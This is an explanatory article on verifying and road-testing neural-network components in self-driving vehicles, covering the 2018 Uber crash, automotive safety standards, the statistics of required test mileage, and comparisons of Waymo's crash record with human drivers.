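# Field testing and theoretical verification of learned components in vehicles

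## What has to be shown about a vehicle that contains learned parts

A vehicle that drives or flies itself runs partly on explicit rules written by engineers and partly on learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data. Cars, trucks and aircraft with both kinds of software now operate in surroundings that nobody can describe in full. Before the public rides in such a vehicle, or shares a road with it, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. One way is field testing, which means operating the real vehicle in its real surroundings and recording what happens. Another is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. How much can be shown by analysis, and how much only by operating the vehicle, depends a good deal on which part of the vehicle is in question.

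The driverless car is the best-documented case. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions, with no human driver needed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's robotaxis turn sensor readings into driving decisions. A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a set of labelled objects. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories for the car. A separate layer then checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based too, though the limits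 it enforces come from physics and traffic law.

Conventional code passes data between the networks and turns the chosen trajectory into commands for the brakes and steering. The full system therefore has three connected parts: written code, learned perception and planning, and the physical road, including its grip, weather and pedestrians. Makers divide the work between written code and learned networks differently. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens Waymo's Gemini-based component to the systems that Tesla and Wayve describe, but calls the whole Waymo design a hybrid because of its sensor fusion encoder. The designs that rely most on learning are "end-to-end", with a single network turning camera pixels directly into a driving command.

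### One decision to brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's design is old, and Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to intervene. But the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the car's decision in fractions of a second, and all three parts appear in it.

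The first errors were in perception, a job that developers now mostly give to learned components. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched back and forth between vehicle and unknown object, then changed to bicycle, then to unknown object again. Each time an object's label changed, a written rule made the software ignore the object's tracking history when predicting its path. The system therefore kept predicting that the pedestrian would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

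Uber's software did not predict that she would be squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then more written rules applied. The software treated any need to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to build up braking faster than 5 m/s³, as an emergency. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second in case of a false alarm. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

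At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. If it had braked to Uber's own maximum, as quickly as Uber's limit on braking build-up allowed, it would have stopped in about 42 metres, or 62 with the one-second delay. These distances can be worked out on paper, and a reviewer reading the code could have found the rule about tracking history, which Uber changed after the crash. But neither the calculation nor the code would have revealed that the system would classify a woman walking beside a bicycle as a vehicle, then as something unknown, then as a bicycle.

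### What an assessor has to work with

Ordinary code comes with a specification, a precise statement of what a component must do, and an assessor can compare the two line by line. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, point out that formal methods traditionally rely on a program's design and code to determine what it does. The design of a neural network determines only how it learns. The code around a network is still worth checking. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a standard bug-finding tool over the source code of YOLO, a widely used object-recognition network, and found memory leaks, along with unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. Fixing these faults would make the program more reliable but would not show whether YOLO recognises people.

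An assessor who has a network's weights has exact numbers to calculate with, but no full specification to check them against. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They answer that rules can only partly define such human categories and that examples are needed for the rest, which is why developers use machine learning for them. Because pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, a filter can reject any "pedestrian" taller than that, but this rule cannot distinguish pedestrians from other objects under nine feet. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) therefore proposes requiring both the strongest available partial specification and a second specification for the training and test data, so that the data cover the possible inputs and represent them fairly. Checking whether the data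 represent a road fairly requires observing that road.

The road also has no source code or specification. In Tempe, the median strip had brickwork that looked like a footpath, next to signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing. A count made for the NTSB recorded 66 pedestrians in one day on a stretch with no sidewalks. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks, which would have made any earlier exact description of the place out of date.

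Developers respond by limiting where and when the system may drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced the map boundary, and operators had to watch for bad weather. An ODD narrows the safety claim, since developers don't have to show that the car can handle snow if it never drives in snow. But it does not list what can happen within those limits. The fatal crash happened on a dry, mapped route, within the speed limit, and in darkness, which Uber's ODD allowed.

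### Pass mark, procedure and evidence

People use "test standard" to mean a pass mark, a test procedure and the evidence that the mark has been met. In a human driving test, these are the number of errors the candidate may make, the set of manoeuvres to perform and the completed score sheet. For a vehicle, the pass mark is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable performance, the test procedure is what the assessor does to the vehicle or its software, and the evidence is whatever supports the claim that this particular vehicle meets the mark. Each of the three can come from analysis or experience.

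The pass mark for a vehicle can depend partly on experience. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) wanted to limit the steering error of small end-to-end networks that steer a simulated car. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, so geometry gives a margin of 0.668 metres on either side. To convert that margin into a maximum steering error, they also needed to know how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane, and they fitted that number to simulated drives. Other pass marks come entirely from experience. When Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, the standard is human drivers' crash record, which no one can derive from first principles.

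Test procedures and evidence can also come from either analysis of the network or experience on the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists test methods of both kinds. One searches for revealing test cases using the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. Others are tests that engineers devise from faults found in the field. For evidence, Ghalan and colleagues compute from a network's weights how far its steering can drift, while Waymo cites the miles its cars have driven.

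Each of the three things can come from theory or testing, which gives at least eight combinations, and the steering example mixes the two within a single pass mark. It is therefore too coarse to ask whether a whole vehicle should be judged by theory or by testing. A regulator could reasonably take a pass mark from crash statistics, choose the scenarios by analysis and accept a proof for one component.

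### Faults, shortfalls and the standards that cover them

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks a system against its written specification, by tests or by proof. Validation checks that the finished vehicle is safe in real use, including in situations the specification left out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. In the process it describes, verification deals with hazardous scenarios that the developers already know, while validation searches for unknown ones and adds them to the known list. The process ends when the developers judge the remaining risk small enough, which requires an estimate of how often a vehicle will meet a situation nobody thought of. SMIRK's ODD was deliberately minimal, but the safety case for its learned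 component (the structured argument, with evidence, that the component is acceptably safe) was still large.

A vehicle may meet its specification perfectly and still be dangerous. Uber's system recorded no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. It worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. Poor perception of people walking bicycles is what the standards call a functional insufficiency, as opposed to a fault such as a broken sensor or a programming bug. A functional insufficiency may appear only under some triggering condition.

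Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, follow this distinction:

- ISO 26262, in its current edition ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether a component fails at random or the design contains a systematic error.
- ISO 21448, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain in a system free of such faults because its specification has gaps or its sensors and algorithms are not good enough.
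- ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both of these to the AI elements of a vehicle.

One car can need all three. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers a trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and any ordinary code inside the AI system.

ISO 26262 is the oldest of these and fits learned components worst. It organises development as a V. Engineers refine safety goals into increasingly detailed requirements down the left side until they reach code, then test each level against its requirements up the right side. Salay and colleagues observe that this process requires a complete specification at every level. A learned component has a training set in place of the lowest-level specification, so the requirement is only implicit in the examples. The set is necessarily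 incomplete and is not guaranteed to be representative. The trained network's agreement with the examples is weak evidence that it meets the requirement, since training consists of making it agree. Some of the standard's recommended techniques, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, do not apply to a network at all. End-to-end designs fit even less well, because ISO 26262 is written for systems made of separate units, and any units one can discern inside a single network may change when developers retrain it on slightly different data.

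ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on how to build an argument for each project because, according to ISO, the range of uses and the pace of change make a detailed list of requirements impossible. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements both from analysis and from insufficiencies found during operation, so the written requirements depend partly on what is learned on the road. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), which compares these documents with several others, concludes that they still do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep neural networks. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

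### Finite tests and incomplete models

The case against relying on tests is that they cover only finitely many conditions. The strength of fog, for example, varies continuously, and tests can sample only some of its values. Ghalan and colleagues compared camera images at 133 positions on one of their simulated roads. Testing every combination of just ten disturbance strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ runs. A proof can cover the whole continuous range in one calculation.

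The objection to relying on proof is that a proof covers only what its model contains. Ghalan and colleagues consider describing the disturbances a greater obstacle for formal methods than solving the mathematics. They left rain out of their study because the simulator renders it with a random element that their description could not represent, so their results do not cover rain. Waymo argues more broadly that there is "no substitute" for miles with no human at the wheel, since these turn up situations that simulation and supervised driving smooth over. Waymo is not neutral, because it promotes its own record of more than 200 million such miles, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A fleet on the road encounters rain whether or not anyone has modelled it. Statistical analysis is then needed to determine how many miles the fleet must cover before its record proves anything.

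## How many miles of driving prove a given level of safety

The method for calculating how many test miles are needed comes from aviation and is older than driverless cars. Designers of computers that control aircraft have traditionally aimed for a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion on a flight of one to ten hours. In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long this kind of flight-control software would have to run to show that it met the target, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

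Software does not wear out, so its faults are there from the start, but failures occur at random because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the probability of no failures in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Testers can rarely run more than ten copies because these systems are so expensive.

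Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to below 0.001 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the strictest aviation target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because testing reveals a bug only when it causes a failure, which this one would rarely do.

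Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how much a test should change an assessor's confidence. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only a one-half chance of surviving the next 1,000. Strigini later summarised the argument on a system-safety mailing list, in an exchange that Chambers (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The hours flown before certification add almost nothing to an assessor's existing confidence in a claim of one accident per billion flying hours.

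Road deaths are much more common than the failures in these aviation examples, so the mileage required for cars is large but not absurd. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, compared with the 10 billion hours in Butler and Finelli's example.

### Driving without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated the required mileage in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their simplest calculation assumes a test in which nobody dies.

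Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. Then R = 1 − F is the probability of getting through a mile without one, and Rⁿ is the probability of getting through n miles. The tester wants to rule out a car that is no better than the pass mark, so the test must be long enough that such a car would probably not finish it with a clean record. If C is the confidence level, the tester sets Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and takes logarithms:

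n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −2.996. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as the pass mark would fail this test 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that the car is safe. The 95% level is a convention, and the required mileage depends heavily on it. A 99% level would take about 422 million miles, while a 50% level, which Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept for components, would take only about 64 million.

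When failures are rare, the 95% formula reduces to dividing three by the target rate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule for industrial software, where showing fewer than one failure in a million hours takes three million hours without a failure. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the car standard ISO 21448 uses the formula to decide when a road test may stop, counting hazardous behaviour instead of deaths. The developer must also argue that the test routes cover the relevant scenarios, which no formula can establish.

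### Allowing for some deaths

A test that permits no deaths is short, but it often fails fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none and passing. This probability of passing a fleet that deserves to pass is called the test's power.

The tester can improve these odds by allowing a death or two and driving further. Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so if the expected number of deaths is m, the probability of seeing none is e^(−m), and the probability of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m). The second probability falls to 5% when m is 4.74. Human drivers would cause an average of 4.74 deaths in 435 million miles, so if a fleet drives that far with only one death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below the human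 rate. NIST's *Duane plots*, part of a reliability handbook from the US standards institute, includes a table of values like 4.74 for larger numbers of failures. The table below converts the first few into miles and adds the chance that the half-as-deadly fleet would pass.

| Deaths allowed | Expected deaths at the human rate | Miles needed at 95% confidence | Chance that a fleet half as deadly passes |
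|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 39% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 46% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting, because a developer who extends the test after each death gets several attempts at passing, and the true confidence drops below 95%.

### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

Measuring a fleet's death rate takes more miles than showing that it is below a threshold. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. A Poisson count of x deaths typically varies by about √x, so a 95% interval extends about 1.96√x on either side. This equals 20% of x when x is about 96. At the human death rate, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths.

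They then asked what it would take to show that a fleet is better than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and L the fleet's true rate, their formula is

n = L × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.842 to 80% power. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers needs about 11 billion miles to demonstrate it, which would take the 100-car fleet 518 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99, and the test has to distinguish these two numbers despite random variation in both. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the requirement to 5 billion miles, but then a fleet that is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of demonstrating it.

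The required mileage depends most on the size of the improvement because the difference between the rates is squared. The formula gives 215 billion miles to show a 5% improvement and 1.1 billion to show a 50% improvement.

Injuries and crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so the same three calculations give far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock used human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

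| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A developer can therefore establish a record on injuries long before it has one on deaths. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate assumes that the ratio between them is the same for software as for human drivers. The ratio could differ if, for example, a car avoids nearly all low-speed collisions but has a rare weakness at high speed.

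Derek Jones, another contributor to the mailing-list exchange, called it silly to say that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years, because nothing limits a fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. The 100-car fleet would have needed nine years to drive Waymo's 200 million driverless miles. As Chambers quotes him, Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test driving can justify letting a vehicle onto the roads in large numbers, rather than how to judge a fleet already there. He compared this to certifying an airliner. Most large airliners turn out to have low accident rates, but before a new type carries passengers, the regulator has to decide whether it will be an exception. Jones's arithmetic is right, but if his 100,000 cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would kill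 about 96 people while collecting the evidence.

### Where the normal approximation fails

Kalra and Paddock's formulas for precision and improvement approximate the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution, which it closely resembles when the count is large. After x deaths, the approximate 95% upper limit on the expected number is x + 1.645√x. They recommend this approximation only when the expected number of failures is above 30, and exact limits otherwise.

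After 30 deaths, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 39.0, close to the exact 40.7. After one death, it gives 2.6, while the exact limit is 4.7. After no deaths, it gives zero, which would mean that a single mile driven without a death is enough to prove a fleet safer than human drivers. This happens because the shortcut estimates random variation from the number of deaths observed, so with no deaths it estimates no variation.

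The same problem affects the improvement formula, which Kalra and Paddock apply to improvements as large as 90%. For a fleet that is 90% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 70 million miles, about a quarter of the failure-free minimum. Human drivers would cover 70 million miles without a death 47% of the time, so such a record proves very little. With exact Poisson limits, the fleet needs 435 million miles with at most one death, a test it has a 92% chance of passing. For a 50% improvement, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles, while the exact requirement is about 1.8 billion with at most 12 deaths. For road deaths, the expected count falls below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%.

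These corrections strengthen Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, since the exact totals are larger than theirs. But they matter for anyone who uses the formula to judge a fleet that seems far safer than human drivers, because that is where the formula most understates the miles needed.

### What the calculation takes for granted

All these totals assume that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a review of statistical work on automated vehicles, attributes the popularity of models with these assumptions to mathematical convenience. They are especially convenient for fleets because, as NIST explains, a constant rate means that ten machines running for 100 hours each provide as much evidence as one running for 1,000.

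The risk per mile varies with driving conditions, and is lower on a dry motorway at noon than on an icy street at night. The calculation still holds if the test miles contain the same mix of conditions as later use, because only the average risk then matters. If they don't, even a very long record can mislead. A car could drive 275 million miles in Phoenix without a death and still kill someone every million miles in snow.

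Ladkin and Littlewood set a stricter condition, that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. One of their examples is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The mode does not appear in the operating record because nobody used it in normal service. If a new user's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail despite its long clean history. In another example, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

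Independence is also doubtful. Every car in a fleet runs the same software and has the same faults, so one event can affect many cars at once. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* mentions a power cut that leaves large numbers of robotaxis requesting human help at the same time. Deaths also cluster, because one crash can kill several people. If every fatal crash killed two people, there would be half as many fatal crashes as deaths, and the failure-free test would need 550 million miles.

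The human benchmark is less certain than a figure like 1.09 implies. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known to calculate a best case, but explained why it isn't. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. Official figures also omit crashes that people don't report, and one study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that they miss about a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes. The rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the US road-safety regulator, puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The failure-free test would have taken 173 million miles against the 1994 rate and would take 294 million against the latest one. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writes that companies have an incentive to choose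 a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their own driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones.

The most troublesome assumption in practice is that the software stays the same. Koopman points out that every update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the experience gathered before it. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that a fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault may be. The conservative rule is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the experience since the last fix.

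This rule is severe for a car with weekly updates. The 100-car fleet would drive about 420,000 miles between updates. A week without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 710 per 100 million miles, which is about 650 times the human rate. Driving 275 million miles in a week would take about 65,000 cars running around the clock.

Most software updates probably change very little about how a car drives, so discarding the whole mileage record after each one seems wasteful. Deciding how much of the record to keep requires evidence about what changed in the software, which mileage cannot provide. Strigini accepts that the calculation's assumptions are normally wrong but still defends it as a check. If a company's miles would not support its safety claim even if the software and roads stayed the same, they will not support it when both keep changing.

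### Many rare hazards

Developers also use road testing to find problems and fix them. Whether this makes a car much safer depends on how the remaining risk is divided among hazards. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this with two imaginary cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Both cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and both drive a billion test miles.

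The first car has 100 possible surprises, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. During the test, the car encounters each one about ten times. If the developers fix them all, the car has no surprises left.

The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles, so it also meets one surprise per million miles. But in a billion miles it meets only about 1% of the possible surprises. Even if the developers fix every one it meets, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

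The second car's risk has a heavy tail, meaning that much of it comes from many kinds of event, each very rare. These hazards may have nothing in common, so fixing one may not prevent another. In his later essay, Koopman compares testing such a car to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample would probably not include a jackpot, which is the outcome that matters most.

Under the Poisson model, the chance of a clean record depends only on the total rate, whether 100 hazards or 100,000 contribute to it, so a heavy tail does not change the 275-million-mile figure. It does change forecasts of how much a car will improve as its hazards are fixed. Before any fixes, both of Koopman's cars have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but fixing the hazards behind them would make the car with 100 hazards perfect and barely improve the car with 100,000.

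The developer can tell the two cars apart by looking for repeats. The first car's 1,000 surprises are the same 100 events over and over, whereas nearly all of the second car's are different. As long as most of the problems found in a fleet are new, many more must remain undiscovered.

Koopman's numbers are invented, and his 2018 slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Better evidence for the general pattern comes from ordinary software. Littlewood reproduces Adams's 1984 analysis of faults in nine IBM products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear once in 5,000 years of operation. These faults caused few of the failures at first. Multiplying the number of faults in each class by their frequency shows that, in the first product, the rarest third caused less than 1% of failures, and the most frequent 2% caused about two thirds.

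If IBM's programmers had fixed every fault in that product that appeared more often than once in 500 years, they would have removed about a fifth of the faults but 94% of the failures. To remove the other 6% of failures, they would have had to find the remaining four fifths of the faults, each of which might take centuries to appear. A 94% reduction in failures might be enough for office software, but the remaining 6% could still exceed the failure rate allowed for a car.

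A fleet's early progress is therefore a poor guide to its later progress. The common hazards appear first and account for most of the early improvement, so extending a straight line from the first few years will overestimate later gains. Koopman also doubts that every fix works. He suspects that unwanted behavior may be hard to train out of an end-to-end network, because engineers must guess which new examples will change it. And as companies add cars and cities, they meet more rare events, including local ones that could not have occurred in their earlier driving. His examples from Pittsburgh include the "Pittsburgh Left", a local driving custom, and students who run across a busy road from their buses just before class.

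## What driverless fleets have shown on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. This is the largest record available, and it is close to the 275 million miles that the failure-free test for deaths requires.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table below gives counts calculated from the rates and differences Waymo publishes. The counts include every crash in which something hit a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault.

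| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is imprecise because it rests on only three crashes. The exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the estimate of 58 expected crashes is right, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%.

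The peer-reviewed version of this comparison, published by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers only 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. At Waymo's current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes in that distance, so an 85% reduction means about two. The interval for a count of two is wide, so the true reduction could have been anything from about 40% to 98%. The extra 215 million miles have mainly raised the lower end of that range.

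Waymo's more recent miles have not yet added serious crashes. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in these crashes relative to the benchmark after 170 million miles, in an earlier update, and a 94% reduction after 220 million, in a June blog post (Waymo, 2026). At today's benchmark rate, both figures correspond to about three crashes, the same as the current count. That count could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

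### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven.

The human crash rate used for comparison has to count crashed vehicles because a fleet's own record does. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it is.

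Waymo then corrects for crashes not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that these make up about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate by about 1.47. The correction uses national data, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not suit every city. Without it, the number of injury crashes expected at the human rate would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

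The last step is to reweight by area. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, where robotaxis spend much of their time, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. This matters most in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If the San Francisco benchmark were double the correct value, the overall reduction would still be about 75%.

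None of this accounts for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Late-night driving is riskier, so a fleet that does more of it than the average driver is at a disadvantage in the comparison.

### An independent count

Waymo is judging its own product. It responds that journals have reviewed its method, that it uses crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did so in July 2026 in *Rise of the machines*, which compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

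Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human count, while another group of researchers removed minor crashes from the fleet's count. They read the company-written descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, and kept every "maybe" in the fleet's count.

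The comparison included 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The two methods give nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, although they use very different rates. Waymo compares 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Teoh and colleagues compare 0.28 with 1.49, a reduction of 81%. This agreement is better evidence than either figure alone, because a mistake in the correction for unreported crashes would affect only one of the methods.

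The results agree less closely within cities. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The IIHS data can't confirm Waymo's 86% reduction for cyclists. They include three cyclist crashes, slightly more than expected at the human rate, and the interval runs from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate.

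Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes (88 of 183) are rear-end collisions, which could mean that the cars brake abruptly and other drivers run into them. But Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit each other, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, an estimate based on only two Waymo crashes.

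Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar result for all American operators combined. Among human drivers, a rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is one. For driverless vehicles the ratio was 0.12, or about one striking vehicle for every eight struck. Without Waymo it was 0.14, but with an interval from zero to 0.45.

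Neither analysis is fully independent. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage, and both analyses relied on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang asked a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these, even though it was told to judge by contact alone. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. The same descriptions might also have misled a human reader.

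### Empty cars, careful drivers and deaths

Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty, as when a robotaxi is on its way to collect a passenger. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS analysis, 31 involved empty cars, and most of these damaged only property. Jang estimated that someone was hurt in 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars and in 28% of driverless crashes. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity.

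Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82% as injuries. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but because some cars travel empty, the injury figure still overstates how much safer a passenger is. Having fewer people at risk is nevertheless a real benefit to the city.

Another complaint is that average human driving is a low standard. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating them does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is a comparison of liability claims over 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle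 Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Liability claims also reflect fault, which crash counts ignore. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the insurers' association NAMIC says that insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims.

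A crash rate also doesn't help judge a single crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Whether a careful driver would already have slowed down depends on the conditions on that street and the car's speed.

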